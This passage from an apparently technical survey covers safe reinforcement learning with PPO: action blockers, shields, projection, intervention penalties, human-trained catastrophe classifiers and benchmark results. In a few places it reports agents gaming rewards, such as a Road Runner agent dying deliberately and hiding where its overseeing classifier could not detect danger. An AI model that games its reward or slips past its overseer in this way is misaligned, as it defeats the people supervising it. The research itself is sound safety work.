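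If the filter cannot find a plan at a later step, it follows the rest of the previous plan, which ends in a safe state. This backup is reliable only if the model is accurate or the plan allows for the largest possible disturbance. According to Krasowski and colleagues, robust planning of this kind is often limited to linear models on fast-moving systems, and moving obstacles are hard to include because the safe end states change over time.

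### Why a changed action is a problem for PPO

DDPG can learn from actions that its current policy would never choose. PPO is on-policy, and its probability ratio makes sense only if the recorded action came from the old policy. When a blocker replaces an action, PPO can record either the proposed action, which the policy sampled but the environment never received, or the executed action, which produced the reward but was not sampled from the policy.

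Krasowski and colleagues compare four ways to record such a step. In all four, the next state is the one the executed action led to.

| Record | Action stored | Reward stored |
|---|---|---|
| Naive | Proposed | As received |
| Adaption penalty | Proposed | As received, minus a penalty |
| Safe action | Executed | As received |
| Both | Proposed and executed, as two records | With the penalty for the proposed action, without it for the executed one |

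With the naive record, the ratio compares the proposed action's probabilities under the new and old policies. The ratio starts at 1 and the samples come from the old policy, so PPO's calculation is valid. PPO effectively treats the blocker as part of the environment. The naive record is unrelated to naive masking, which uses the wrong probabilities.

With the naive record, the agent may learn nothing about danger. If a blocker replaces B and C with A in the three-action example, all three choices earn a reward of 1. Their advantages are zero, so on average the policy does not change. The intervention rate stays at 67%, and the policy still depends entirely on the blocker.

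The adaption penalty keeps the same valid ratio and lowers the advantage of the blocked proposal. With a penalty of 1, A earns 1 while B and C each earn 0. After normalisation, the advantages are +1.41, −0.71 and −0.71, and PPO learns to choose A. A penalty of 0.01 gives the same normalised values, but in a larger problem other differences in reward would outweigh it.

An ordinary fixed penalty in this example has to exceed the break-even value of 20. A penalty for interventions can be far smaller, because the agent never collects B's extra reward and incurs the penalty every time it chooses B. This gives the agent a consistent training signal about a rare danger without any catastrophe occurring.

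### What happens when PPO records the executed action

The safe-action record matches the reward to the action that produced it, but it breaks PPO's assumption that the recorded actions were sampled from the policy. Suppose the designer in the three-action example accepts B, the blocker replaces only C, substituting A, and the policy starts out uniform. The table shows the average push the first gradient step gives each action's score, without normalising the advantages.

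| Record | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | −0.22 | +0.44 | −0.22 |
| Adaption penalty of 1 | −0.11 | +0.56 | −0.44 |
| Safe action | −0.44 | +0.44 | 0 |

With the safe-action record, C never appears in the data, so its score does not change. A appears twice as often as the policy chose it, and only its score falls, because it does worse than B. The update therefore makes C more likely than A, even though the blocker keeps stopping C. With the "both" record, the penalty lowers C's score, but the extra copies of A still distort the update.

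In continuous problems, the effect on the ratio can be large. Suppose the policy in the safety-layer example has a mean of (1, 1) and a standard deviation of 0.5 for each component, and the layer corrects a proposal of (1, 1) to (0.4, 0.2). The policy's probability density at the corrected action is 13.5% of its density at the proposal. If a program stores the density at the proposal but computes the new density at the corrected action, the ratio starts at 0.135, far outside the clip range.

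Using the executed action in both the numerator and denominator makes the ratio start at 1, but the ratio is then very sensitive to changes in the policy. Moving the policy's mean by 0.05 towards (0.4, 0.2) raises the ratio to about 1.22, past the clip limit. The same move changes the proposed action's ratio by about 0.5%.

### The provably safe benchmark

Krasowski and colleagues compared replacement, projection and masking on two simulated tasks. In one, the agent balances a pendulum upright, and in the other, it holds a drone steady against random disturbances. The drone is a "2D quadrotor", which can tilt but moves only up, down and sideways. An action counted as safe if it kept the system in a precomputed region where some safe action is always available, like the region in Stolz and colleagues' quadrotor tasks.

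The experiments covered five algorithms with ten seeds each: PPO with continuous actions, PPO with discrete actions, and three off-policy algorithms. All the blocked agents stayed safe throughout, as the theory requires. On the drone task, random replacement earned more reward on average than projection or masking and intervened less often. Adding a constant penalty for each intervention gave the best average reward and the lowest intervention rate for both replacement and projection. With the penalty, blocked agents earned more reward on average than agents trained without a blocker.

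Those averages include three algorithms that can easily learn from the executed action. The appendix gives separate results for PPO on the drone task, from 30 test episodes after training with the blocker still on. Rewards are negative, so values closer to zero are better.

| Blocker | Record | Continuous PPO: reward / intervention rate | Discrete PPO: reward / intervention rate |
|---|---|---|---|
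| None | – | −0.86 / – | −0.11 / – |
| Random replacement | Naive | −0.39 / 23% | −0.13 / 2% |
| Random replacement | Adaption penalty | −0.28 / 10% | −0.11 / 0% |
| Random replacement | Safe action | −0.43 / 86% | −0.42 / 82% |
| Random replacement | Both | −0.36 / 41% | −0.38 / 32% |
| Failsafe controller | Naive | −0.27 / 27% | −0.34 / 41% |
| Failsafe controller | Adaption penalty | −0.31 / 8% | −0.19 / 1% |
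| Projection | Naive | −0.31 / 47% | −0.34 / 46% |
| Projection | Adaption penalty | −0.33 / 44% | −0.24 / 2% |
| Projection | Safe action | −0.44 / 68% | −0.44 / 74% |
| Projection | Both | −0.39 / 57% | −0.35 / 16% |

The clearest result is that the safe-action record had the lowest reward and the highest intervention rate with both kinds of PPO and both blockers tested with it. With random replacement, the finished policies still needed correction on more than 80% of steps. With projection on the pendulum, discrete PPO scored −0.52 with the safe-action record and between −0.09 and −0.15 with the other three.

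The intervention penalty helped PPO less consistently than the five-algorithm average suggests. It lowered the intervention rate in all six comparisons with the naive record, but in continuous PPO it raised the reward only with random replacement. With the failsafe controller and with projection, the reward fell slightly, by less than the variation between results. Projection still intervened on 44% of steps.

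No replacement method was best in every case. With the naive record, the failsafe controller did better than random replacement in continuous PPO but much worse in discrete PPO. An energy-management study by Ceusters and colleagues, cited in the survey, also found that a failsafe controller outperformed random replacement. Masks did worse than most replacement methods in this benchmark, but it used a simple continuous mask that works only for box-shaped safe sets. Stolz and colleagues later tested more flexible masks, and random replacement did much worse than these on two of four tasks.

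Discrete PPO without a blocker tied for the highest reward in the table, and its finished policies had no violations in the tests. The blocker therefore did not improve the finished policies, but it prevented every safety violation during training, when agents without it did break the rules. Continuous PPO without a blocker still had a violation rate of 94% after training.

Krasowski and colleagues recommend the adaption penalty where practical, and the safe-action record only for off-policy algorithms. They advise against projection unless the designer already has a barrier function or a predictive filter. However, both test tasks reward the agent for staying near the centre of the safe region, so a penalty that pushes it away from the edge reduces its reward only slightly.

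### Action aliasing

Projection makes many unsafe actions indistinguishable to the learner. In the safety-layer example, proposals of (0.7, 0.6), (1, 1) and (1.3, 1.4) all become (0.4, 0.2), so they produce the same reward and next state. Markgraf, Sawant and colleagues (2025), in *Safe Reinforcement Learning using Action Projection*, call this action aliasing. These rewards don't steer the policy toward the first proposal over the second, even though the first is half as far from the safe set.

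Aliasing, where the blocker changes many different proposed actions to the same safe one, can keep a PPO policy from improving. Suppose actions up to 0.5 are safe, and the policy has a mean of 2 and a standard deviation of 0.5. Only about three samples in a batch of 2,048 are safe. The blocker changes all the others to 0.5, so they all earn the same reward. PPO then has almost no information about which way to move the mean, even if the best action is well inside the safe set.

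A constant intervention penalty does not solve this, because it lowers the reward of nearly every sample by the same amount. A penalty that grows with the size of the correction does. The usual choice is

penalty = w × (distance between the proposed and executed actions)²

With w = 1, the average penalty in the example is about 2.5. Moving the mean from 2 to 1.9 reduces it to about 2.2, so PPO can lower the penalty further by continuing to move the mean towards the safe range. This may explain why the constant penalty in Krasowski and colleagues' benchmark helped continuous PPO with projection so little. Markgraf and colleagues cite earlier work in which agents trained with proportional penalties often did better than agents trained with constant penalties or none. They also cite experiments by Bejarano and colleagues that confirmed this on real quadrotors.

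The weight w has the same problem as any fixed penalty. If the best safe action lies at the edge of the safe set, a heavy penalty makes the policy avoid that edge and lose reward. The blocker prevents unsafe actions whatever the weight, so a badly chosen w affects performance and the intervention rate but not safety during training.

### Part of the environment or part of the policy

A designer can treat projection as part of the environment, as the naive record does, or as the last layer of the policy. In the second case, the learner takes the correction into account when it calculates how a change to the network would affect the executed action. That sounds more informative, but aliasing gets in the way. In the safety-layer example, the effect of a small change in the proposal on the executed action is given by the matrix

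| | Change in first component | Change in second component |
|---|---|---|
| Effect on first component | 0.64 | −0.48 |
| Effect on second component | −0.48 | 0.36 |

Moving the proposal straight towards or away from the safe set, in the direction (0.3, 0.4), has no effect, because 0.64 × 0.3 − 0.48 × 0.4 = 0 and the second component is also zero. The gradient can therefore move the proposal along the edge of the safe set but never back inside it.

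Markgraf and colleagues prove that the two approaches have the same best achievable return. They also prove that the two approaches produce identical updates in algorithms that use a stochastic policy, generalised advantage estimation and a value network that depends only on the state. The updates are identical because both approaches use the probability of the proposed action, and the rewards and value estimates are the same.

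PPO has these three features, but the proof does not cover it because clipping would need a separate derivation. The argument appears to apply to PPO too, as long as PPO records the proposed action. Every number in its clipped objective is then the same whether the designer treats the blocker as part of the environment or the policy. An engineer can therefore put the blocker in the environment without changing PPO's code.

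The experiments used A2C, a simpler on-policy relative of PPO, and TD3, an off-policy algorithm with a deterministic policy. The four tasks were balancing a pendulum, holding a drone steady, managing a building's energy use and steering around obstacles to a goal. Each result came from seven training runs. With A2C, the two approaches performed identically, as expected from the theory. A proportional penalty clearly improved A2C on the pendulum and drone tasks and helped slightly with energy management, but slightly reduced performance on the obstacle task. There, the shortest route runs along the edge of the safe region, so a penalty for crossing the edge conflicts with the goal.

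With TD3, treating projection as part of the policy led to several failed training runs. Adding loss terms that penalize the size of the correction fixed this. The best improved version matched or beat the environment approach with penalties on every task, but took 3 to 12 times as long to compute. PPO users would probably gain nothing from the extra computation, since the difference between the two approaches disappears for stochastic policies.

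### Learning from violations that never happened

The size of a correction is a poor guide to danger. A large change of steering may avoid a slight scrape, while a small one may prevent a serious crash. Zhao, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Learn With Imagination*, instead penalise the agent for how unsafe the next state would have been without the blocker. Their algorithm, S-3PO, uses a safety index φ, a number that is higher in more dangerous states and takes account of a robot's distance from obstacles and its speed towards them. (This φ is unrelated to the yes-or-no safety function above.)

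At each step, a monitor projects an unsafe action to a nearby safe one, and a simulator works out where each of the two actions would lead. The "imaginary" cost is

φ(state after the proposed action) − φ(state after the executed action)

The blocker prevents the harm, but the agent still learns how bad it would have been. This avoids a problem with zero-cost limits described in the first section, where only real violations produce samples with a nonzero cost.

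S-3PO requires the largest imaginary cost in an episode to be zero or less on average. To fit this into ordinary reinforcement learning, the program keeps a running maximum and records only its increases. If the imaginary costs in four steps are 0.1, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.5, the recorded increases are 0.1, 0.2, 0 and 0.2, which add up to the maximum of 0.5. The simulator supplies the cost, and a value network learns only to predict future increases.

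Zhao and colleagues tested S-3PO on simulated robots that had to reach a goal without entering hazards or hitting pillars. In a task with a simple wheeled robot and four hazards, S-3PO had no violations during training. After each round of training, they ran the policy for 10,000 steps with the monitor switched off. Across four tasks, S-3PO's average cost per episode was close to zero, and its cost rate was notably lower than those of the constrained methods they compared it with.

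With S-3PO, the monitor's intervention rate fell to around zero. With TRPO and the same monitor but no imaginary cost, the monitor kept intervening. The policy still depended on the monitor, as it does with the naive record in the three-action example. On the four-hazard task, the imaginary cost also led to a lower cost rate than a cost based on the size of the correction.

S-3PO updates its policy with a trust-region step like TRPO's rather than PPO's clipped objective, so these results are indirect evidence about PPO. An engineer could use the same imaginary cost in one of the PPO penalty methods from earlier sections, while the monitor keeps training safe.

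The guarantee of no violations also requires a simulator that matches the real robot exactly, very short time steps, and no more than one obstacle dangerously close at a time. The finished policy can run without the simulator, but without the monitor it is safe only on average. The unmonitored policy's safety cost fell towards zero more slowly with a four-legged robot than with a simpler swimming robot. A designer who cannot accept a single catastrophe would have to keep both the monitor and the simulator running after training.

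## How a blocker decides which actions are unsafe

A blocker can identify unsafe actions using a verified model of the environment's dynamics, a written safety rule with a rough model, human labels, or the agent's own past violations.

| Source of information | Needed in advance | Guarantee | Main cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Verified model | Equations of motion and a bound on sensor error | No violations if the model is right | Expert work on each kind of hazard |
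| Written rule | A formal rule and a list of everything that could happen next | No violations if the list is complete | States multiply with each thing tracked |
| Human labels | A person who can spot danger in time | None | Labelling time, which grows as catastrophes get rarer |
| Past violations | A way to detect violations, and sometimes a safe starting region | None, or a high probability of safety under strong assumptions | Violations while the blocker learns, or heavy computation |

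### A verified model of the dynamics

*Verifiably Safe Exploration for End-to-End Reinforcement Learning* (Hunt, Fulton and colleagues, 2020) combines PPO with a blocker whose rules came from a theorem prover, a program that checks mathematical proofs. The designer supplies equations for how the agent and the hazards move, the possible starting states, and a cautious rule for choosing actions. The prover then checks that an agent following the rule can never reach an unsafe state.

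For an agent that moves along a line towards an obstacle, the rule is

2B(d − ε) > v² + (a + B)(aT² + 2Tv)

where d is the measured distance, v the speed, a the proposed acceleration, B the strongest braking, T the longest time between decisions and ε an allowance for measurement error. The right-hand side is 2B times the distance the agent covers before its next decision plus the distance it then needs to stop. In the previous section, a car travelling at 10 metres per second proposed to accelerate at 2 metres per second squared. The rule allows this only if the obstacle is more than 25.4 metres away, or 26.4 metres with an error allowance of 1 metre.

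The proof covers every speed and distance, and checking an action takes one line of arithmetic. Most of the effort goes into building the model. Hunt and colleagues reused models that other researchers had verified for cruise control and robot navigation.

The agents saw only images, so the blocker needed an object detector to locate the hazards. The detector was trained on artificial scenes made from one picture of each object and one background. The table shows the median of at least four runs per task.

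| Task | PPO: reward / unsafe actions in training | PPO with blocker: reward / unsafe actions |
|---|---|---|
| Collecting some objects and avoiding others | 10.5 / 7,500 | 10.5 / 0 |
| Following another car | 529 / 13,983 | 967 / 0 |
| Reaching a goal | 0.233 / 3,733 | 0.228 / 0 |
| Cleaning up | −0.25 / 3,819 | −0.225 / 0 |

In the cleaning task, the agent could earn extra reward by hitting obstacles and cleaning up the mess this created, but the blocker stopped the agent from doing this.

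The guarantee holds only if the detector's error stays within ε, the equations cover every motion that can occur, and a safe action always exists. The first condition is hard to check, although Hunt and colleagues call their assumptions mild, because the detector is a neural network and the proof does not cover how well it handles an unfamiliar image. An earlier method by Fulton and Platzer also monitored whether the system moved as the equations predicted, which can reveal that the equations are wrong.

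### A shield built from a written rule

In *Safe Reinforcement Learning via Shielding* (2017), Alshiekh, Bloem and colleagues build a blocker from a rule in temporal logic, a formal language for statements about what must happen always, next or eventually. They call this blocker a shield.

One of their examples is a water tank that holds 100 litres and must never overflow or run dry. An open valve lets in 1 to 2 litres per second, and up to 1 litre per second flows out. After the valve opens or closes, it must stay that way for three seconds. A program builds the shield in four steps:

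1. It converts the rule into a small machine that tracks what the rule depends on, such as the time since the valve last moved.
2. It reads in the designer's rough model, which lists how the water level could change in each second.
3. It combines the two into a game in which the environment may make any move the model allows. The tank's game has 602 states.
4. It finds the states from which the agent can avoid a violation whatever the environment does. The shield allows only actions that are certain to lead to one of these states.

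The finished shield forbids opening the valve when the tank holds more than 93 litres. At 94 litres, three seconds of maximum inflow with no outflow would fill the tank. The program calculated this limit from what could happen in later seconds, as the rule does not include it.

Alshiekh and colleagues prove that the agent never breaks the rule as long as the environment behaves as the model allows, and that the shield always leaves at least one action available. They also prove that the shield blocks an action only if the model allows some sequence of events, however improbable, in which a violation becomes unavoidable. In the three-action example, such a shield would forbid B as well as C.

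The game needs a state for every combination of the rule's states and the model's states. If two such tanks fed each other, their joint game could have about 360,000 (602²) states, and three tanks could need 218 million. Details that don't affect safety add no states, so a shield can be small even when the task is complex. The shields for two grid worlds, a simulated car and the tank each took about two seconds or less to build.

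The experiments used Q-learning, SARSA and DQN, which learn the values of actions, and did not test PPO. Shielded agents obeyed their rules throughout and often learned faster than unshielded ones. The proof that learning still converges requires the agent to observe both the environment and the shield's internal state. Otherwise, the allowed actions could differ at the same water level for no reason the agent could observe. A PPO policy should therefore also take the shield's state as input.

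*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes a blocker, called a shield, that allows a small amount of risk. The designer specifies which states can follow which, and the program estimates the probabilities of these transitions while the agent trains. In the main experiments, the shield allowed an action if the agent could then keep the risk of a violation over the next 100 steps to 5% or less. The agents used Q-learning on five tasks with at most 2,000 states. In most tasks, they caused about as many violations as agents whose shield had the true probabilities.

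### The 2017 human-intervention study

People can often recognise dangers they would struggle to define formally. Saunders and colleagues had a person block an agent's catastrophic actions, trained a classifier to imitate the person's decisions, and then let the classifier take over the blocking. They tested this on three Atari games.

| Game | Catastrophe | Algorithm | Response to a blocked action |
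|---|---|---|---|
| Pong | The paddle goes near the bottom of the screen | A3C | Move the paddle up |
| Space Invaders | The agent shoots its own barriers | Double DQN | Keep the movement but remove the shot |
| Road Runner | The agent loses a life on Level 1 | A3C | Make the agent choose again |

A3C is a policy gradient method, like PPO, and Double DQN is a version of DQN. The person didn't need to be good at the games, because moving away at the last moment could prevent any of these catastrophes.

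The person watched a slowed-down game for about four and a half hours. The program recorded every state and action, and whether the person had blocked the action. Saunders and colleagues then trained an image classifier on these records. They set its threshold low, so that it would block some harmless actions rather than miss a catastrophe. The classifier then checked the agent's actions at full speed for 12 to 24 hours.

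In Pong and Space Invaders, the agents caused no catastrophes and still played well. In Road Runner, the blocker cut the death rate fiftyfold, from 0.005 per frame to 0.0001, which is still about 100 deaths per million frames.

Saunders and colleagues also trained agents with penalties alone. In Pong and Road Runner, each penalty was larger than the best score an agent could achieve in an episode. These agents caused far fewer catastrophes than agents with no oversight, but they never completely stopped causing them.

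In Pong, the agent kept attempting catastrophic actions because it forgot the danger, and PPO also forgets a danger once it disappears from its data. Even after the agent had mastered the game, the probability it gave to a catastrophic action ranged from one in a billion to 0.3. It attempted 0.012 catastrophes per episode with learning switched on. Switching learning off reduced this to 0.003, or to zero if the agent always took its most probable action. A blocker therefore has to stay on after the agent appears to have learned the danger.

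The Pong blocker also stopped every catastrophe by agents with different networks and algorithms, including one that had previously earned rewards for entering the forbidden zone.

In Road Runner, dying at the right moment makes the agent repeat Level 1, where it can earn more points than on Level 2. An early blocker prevented the usual way of doing this, but after 16 million frames the agent found that it could wait in the top right corner for its pursuer, the Coyote, to kill it. The classifier did not recognise the danger there, and the death rate rose almost to the level of an agent with no blocker. Saunders and colleagues then spent 20 minutes correcting labels in the 20,000 training frames and retrained the classifier, which cut the average death rate by a factor of 20.

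### How long labelling takes

Saunders and colleagues estimate the time a person needs as

time per label × frames per catastrophe × catastrophes needed

A blocker is easiest to train before the agent learns to avoid catastrophes, because the classifier needs examples of attempted ones. In Pong, it needed 120. Labeling a frame took 0.8 seconds and one frame in 166 initially showed an attempt, so collecting the examples would take about 4.4 hours. Once the agent had learned to avoid the unsafe zone, only about one frame in 100,000 showed an attempt, and collecting the same number would take 110 days of continuous labeling.

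Catastrophes that occur only late in a game take more human time to label. In *Montezuma's Revenge*, an agent might need 100 million frames to reach all the rooms with ledges it could fall from. Saunders and colleagues estimate that watching those frames would take a person at least a year.

The agent's behaviour also determines which dangers the person sees. After a person stopped the Space Invaders agent from shooting the left barrier, it stayed to the left of that barrier and rarely approached the other two. Collecting examples for all three barriers would have taken an estimated 70 hours, so Saunders and colleagues started some episodes in the centre or on the right.

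Human labels can also be ambiguous. *MILE* (2025) points out that a person supervising a robot usually has to intervene before seeing its action, and weighs the likely harm against the effort of intervening. A frame without an intervention may therefore show an action that the person failed to predict or didn't think worth stopping.

### Reducing the human work

In *Improving Safety in Reinforcement Learning Using Model-Based Architectures and Human Intervention*, Prakash, Khatwani and colleagues (2019) tried to make better use of human labelling time. Their agent first learned a model that predicted the next state and reward, and used it to plan actions. A person supervised up to 1,000 steps before a trained blocker took over. They then used the successful episodes to get a starting policy for REINFORCE, a simple policy gradient algorithm.

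| Method | Catastrophes: 4×4 grid | Catastrophes: island |
|---|---|---|
| REINFORCE | 162 | 188 |
| REINFORCE with blocker | 54 | 157 |
| Hybrid | 49 | 100 |
| Hybrid with blocker | 7 | 22 |

On the island task, where the agent had to avoid water, the REINFORCE blocker recognised 96% of the dangerous actions in a test set but reduced catastrophes by only about a sixth. The hybrid's blocker recognised 100% in its own test, but the agent still caused 22 catastrophes. High accuracy on a test set therefore does not show that a blocker will work during training, when the agent may reach situations that the test set lacks.

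The smaller student study *AI Safe Exploration* by Koivisto, Crockett and Spångberg (2019) also replaced a human overseer with a blocker in simulated grid environments. The agent avoided catastrophes and reached the goal in 17 of 18 runs. With so few runs, the true failure rate could plausibly be as high as 27%.

Recent work on physical robots automates more of the overseer's job. *UniIntervene* (2026) uses past interventions to learn when to take over and how to recover. This led to fewer human interventions during training. It found that slow, unproductive exploration took more human effort than catastrophic failure, so it mainly detects when a robot is stuck. *UniIntervene++* (2026) trains the intervention agent alongside the policy and keeps a human as a backup for safety.

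### Learning from past violations

Without a model or labels, the blocker can learn from the agent's own violations. *Safe Reinforcement Learning through Phasic Safety Oriented Policy Optimization* (Dey, Dasgupta and Dey, 2023) does this with PPO. Its method, PSPO, trains a random forest, which combines the votes of many decision trees, to predict whether an action will break a rule at the next step. If the predicted risk is too high, the policy samples another action.

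PSPO also trains a second policy on executed and blocked actions, with a penalty for the blocked ones. The main policy then copies the second policy in states where the blocker intervened or a violation occurred. This is meant to make the main policy less dependent on the blocker.

Dey and colleagues compared PSPO with PPO that had only a penalty. An episode ended as soon as the agent broke a rule.

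| Task | PPO with penalty: failed episodes | PSPO: failed episodes |
|---|---|---|
| Balancing a pole, discrete actions | 813 of 1,510 (54%) | 715 of 1,408 (51%) |
| Balancing a pole, continuous actions | 1,807 of 2,120 (85%) | 1,505 of 1,823 (83%) |
| Lunar lander, discrete actions | 552 of 1,108 (50%) | 421 of 1,144 (37%) |
| Lunar lander, continuous actions | 591 of 1,417 (42%) | 263 of 1,099 (24%) |

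PSPO had fewer failures on every task, but it still had hundreds on each. The largest improvement was on the continuous lander task, where the risk threshold was 1. At that setting, the blocker could stop an action only if the forest predicted a violation with probability 1, so the second policy probably accounts for much of the gain.

A blocker can also learn from violations in a different environment. *A Safe Exploration Strategy for Model-free Task Adaptation in Safety-constrained Grid Environments* (2024) trains a classifier on unsafe states and reuses it in new grids that work similarly. When the classifier predicts danger, a predefined safe policy takes over. The PPO-based option shielding described in the section on masks also did better when its predictor was trained beforehand.

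### Blocking when the prediction is uncertain

Lin, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Almost surely safe exploration and exploitation for deep reinforcement learning*, try to avoid violations even while the blocker is learning. Their version of PPO, called SPPO, receives a number for the safety of each state it visits, such as the distance to the nearest obstacle. A Gaussian process, a statistical method that estimates its own uncertainty, predicts the safety of nearby states. SPPO relies on a cautious lower estimate:

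predicted safety − b × uncertainty

where b sets the level of caution. Suppose the predicted safety is 0.9, the uncertainty is 0.2 and b is 2. The lower estimate is 0.5, so the state counts as safe if the limit is 0.4. If the uncertainty were 0.3, the estimate would be 0.3 and the state would not count as safe.

A state joins the safe set only if it and every state the agent could reach from it in one step pass the safety test. When the agent leaves the safe set, SPPO resets the episode instead of changing the action. The safe set grows as the agent gathers data.

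Lin and colleagues prove that states in the set are safe with a probability the designer chooses. The proof assumes that safety changes smoothly between neighbouring states, that the designer knows a safe starting region, and that a single step can move the agent only a limited distance. The method also needs a recovery policy that can always return the agent to the start. Returning the agent is easy in a simulator but may be difficult for a real drone in mid-air.

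In four simulated tasks with ten seeds each, SPPO kept the average cost close to zero throughout training, although a few violations occurred. On one task, three constrained methods ended with a cost of about 2 per episode. The state in each task had only a few coordinates. Computation grows rapidly as coordinates are added, partly because SPPO has to check points all around the current state. With ten points per dimension, it would have to check 100 points in two dimensions and a trillion in twelve.

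### What a small error rate adds up to

Suppose an agent trains for a million steps, 1% of its proposed actions are catastrophic, and the blocker misses one in every thousand of those. The number of catastrophes is

1,000,000 × 0.01 × 0.001 = 10

To reduce the expected number to 0.1, the blocker could miss only one catastrophic action in 100,000.

Error rates this low are hard to test for. If a blocker catches all 120 catastrophic actions in a test, its true miss rate could still be about 2.5%. To show with 95% confidence that the rate is below one in a thousand, the blocker must catch about 3,000 catastrophic actions without a miss. At the speed of the Pong study, a person would need about 110 hours to collect that many.

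The real number of catastrophes can be much higher than ten, because the calculation assumes that the agent keeps proposing the same mix of actions. If an action that the blocker misses earns a high reward, PPO makes it more likely. Suppose the policy picks such an action once in 1,000 steps, and each update raises its probability by a fifth. After 26 updates, the probability is over 11%. Those 26 batches of 2,048 steps contain about 1,160 catastrophes, compared with 53 if the probability had stayed constant. The Road Runner agent found its hiding place through this kind of search.

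Saunders and colleagues suggest bringing the human back to do more labelling as the agent's behaviour changes. Alternatively, the program could call in the human only in unfamiliar or dangerous situations, but it would then have to recognise every new kind of catastrophe in time.

### Blocking too late

A blocker may detect a danger too late for any action to prevent it. At 10 metres per second, the car in the earlier example needs 10 metres to stop. If the blocker starts braking only 5 metres from a wall, the car still hits the wall at about 7 metres per second.

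PSPO labels an action unsafe only if the next state breaks a rule, so it can miss an earlier mistake that made the violation unavoidable. When a pole is already falling, for example, every available action may lead to a violation. This may be one reason why PSPO prevented so few failures on the pole-balancing tasks.

Brorholt and colleagues varied how many steps ahead their shield looked in two tasks. In the crossroads task, the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one with a delayed risk. In the gravity task, it collects rewards near a gravity well that can pull it in. The table shows average results from 100 runs.

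| Steps ahead | Crossroads: reward / unsafe episodes | Gravity: reward / unsafe episodes |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 24.61 / 47.1% |
| 25 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 22.16 / 21.5% |
| 75 | 9.57 / 40.1% | 13.55 / 6.9% |
| 100 | 5.12 / 0% | 8.27 / 4.0% |
| 200 | 5.12 / 0% | 1.24 / 1.5% |

On the crossroads task, looking 75 steps ahead was no safer than looking 6 steps ahead. By the time the shield detected the danger, the agent had already committed to the risky road. On the gravity task, each increase in the number of steps the shield looked ahead made the agent safer but reduced its reward.

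A learned blocker may reach a state where no action passes its safety test. After a set number of failed attempts, PSPO carries out the policy's first proposal, even though the blocker judged it unsafe. Brorholt and colleagues' shield instead allows the action with the lowest estimated risk and any others within one percentage point of it. In an aircraft task, the shield used this fallback most of the time, and about 8% of the final policy's episodes were unsafe. Designers should therefore record how often a blocker uses its fallback, since the usual safety limit does not apply on those steps.

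### Blocking too much

Lowering the blocking threshold lets fewer catastrophic actions through but blocks more harmless ones. If 1% of proposed actions are catastrophic and the blocker also stops 5% of the harmless ones, then in a million steps it stops about 10,000 catastrophic actions and 49,500 harmless ones. If the agent needs one of those blocked harmless actions to reach the goal, it can never find the reward.

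Over-blocking can also prevent the blocker from improving. Suppose the limit on risk is 20% and the data so far put an action's risk between 10% and 30%. A cautious blocker uses the 30% figure and blocks the action, so the agent never collects the data that might show the action is acceptable. An optimistic blocker uses the 10% figure and allows it. Brorholt and colleagues kept the cautious blocker but let the agent ignore it and choose a random action on 5% of steps. In the three-action example, this would cause about 38 catastrophes in every batch of 2,048 steps, even if the blocker worked perfectly on the other 95%.

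Even with these random actions, the agent earned only 8.27 on the gravity task with the cautious shield, compared with 19.86 with a shield that used the true probabilities. The final policies were about equally safe, with violations in 4.0% and 4.5% of episodes.

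## Comparisons with other safe reinforcement learning methods

Penalised PPO is one of several ways to solve a CMDP. Benchmarks often compare it with six other methods, most of which use parts of TRPO or PPO. None of the six has an action blocker, so, as with penalised PPO, the agent learns about danger only from costs it has already incurred.

### The main alternatives

*Constrained Policy Optimization* (Achiam, Held and colleagues, 2017) introduced CPO, which adds a cost constraint to TRPO. At each update, CPO looks for the policy with the highest predicted reward among policies close to the old one whose predicted cost is within the limit. CPO recalculates its multiplier from scratch at every update, whereas PPO-Lagrangian adjusts its multiplier gradually. If no nearby policy meets the limit, CPO takes a recovery step that lowers the cost without regard to reward.

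In the three-action example, the uniform policy is far over the limit, so CPO would start with recovery steps. With exact cost measurements and a cap of 0.01 on the KL divergence, it would need eight or nine updates to get within the limit, during which the agent would cause more than 3,000 catastrophes. PPO-Lagrangian with a step size of 10 causes about 7,750 before its multiplier reaches the break-even value.

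Achiam and colleagues prove that a CPO update can exceed the cost limit by at most

√(2δ) × γε / (1 − γ)²

where δ is the cap on KL divergence and ε is the largest average cost advantage of the new policy's actions in any state. With δ = 0.01 and γ = 0.99, this is 1,400 times ε. If a step costs at most 1, the discounted cost can never exceed 100, so the bound is useful only when ε is well below 0.07.

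CPO did much better in the original experiments than this bound guarantees. The tasks resembled AntCircle and PointGather, which the P3O study later used. CPO brought the cost almost directly to the limit, while a learned multiplier often corrected too much or too little. On the circle task with a four-legged robot, the multiplier method kept the cost roughly within the limit until around iteration 350, when the robot learned to run and the cost rose sharply. Starting the multiplier at 1,000 prevented violations with a simple point robot but could greatly reduce its reward.

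FOCOPS, which fits the policy network to an ideal constrained update, also limits how far each update can move the policy. Like PPO, it uses only first-order gradients, but it doesn't clip the probability ratio.

CRPO takes a step that raises reward when the estimated cost is within the limit and one that lowers cost otherwise, so it needs no multiplier. *SafeOR-Gym* (2025), a benchmark of operations research problems, includes a version of CRPO that uses PPO's objective for the reward steps. In the three-action example, CRPO would repeatedly push the share of B above 50% and pull it back below.

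Constrained TRPO (C-TRPO) changes how the algorithm measures the distance between two policies. Milosevic, Müller and Scherf (2025), in *Embedding Safety into RL*, added this term to the KL divergence:

β × [ x − (m − x) log(m / (m − x)) ]

In this term, m is the remaining cost allowance, x is the predicted rise in cost and β sets the term's strength. C-TRPO treats an update that would exceed the allowance as infinitely far away. With β = 1 and a distance cap of 0.01, an update can raise the predicted cost by at most about 0.44 when 10 units of allowance remain, and by about 0.14 when one unit remains. CPO does not restrict cost increases until an update would cross the limit. If a policy exceeds the limit, C-TRPO updates it only to lower cost until it is well inside the limit again.

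Sauté, the method from *Saute RL*, adds the remaining safety budget to the agent's observed state, so the agent can act more cautiously when little budget is left. Once the budget runs out, the agent receives a penalty instead of its usual reward. The method aims to limit the safety cost of each episode rather than the average over many.

SAC-Lagrangian combines a Lagrange multiplier with Soft Actor-Critic (SAC), an off-policy algorithm that maximises reward plus an entropy bonus. Unlike PPO, SAC stores past experience, so it can learn from the same catastrophe many times.

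### Safety Gym

In 2019, Ray and colleagues created Safety Gym, a common set of tests for safe exploration. Its 18 constrained environments combine three robots, three tasks and two levels of difficulty. A point robot, a car or a four-legged robot called Doggo must reach goals, press buttons or push a box while avoiding hazards such as fragile vases and moving objects. The layout changes at the start of every episode, so an agent cannot memorise a safe route.

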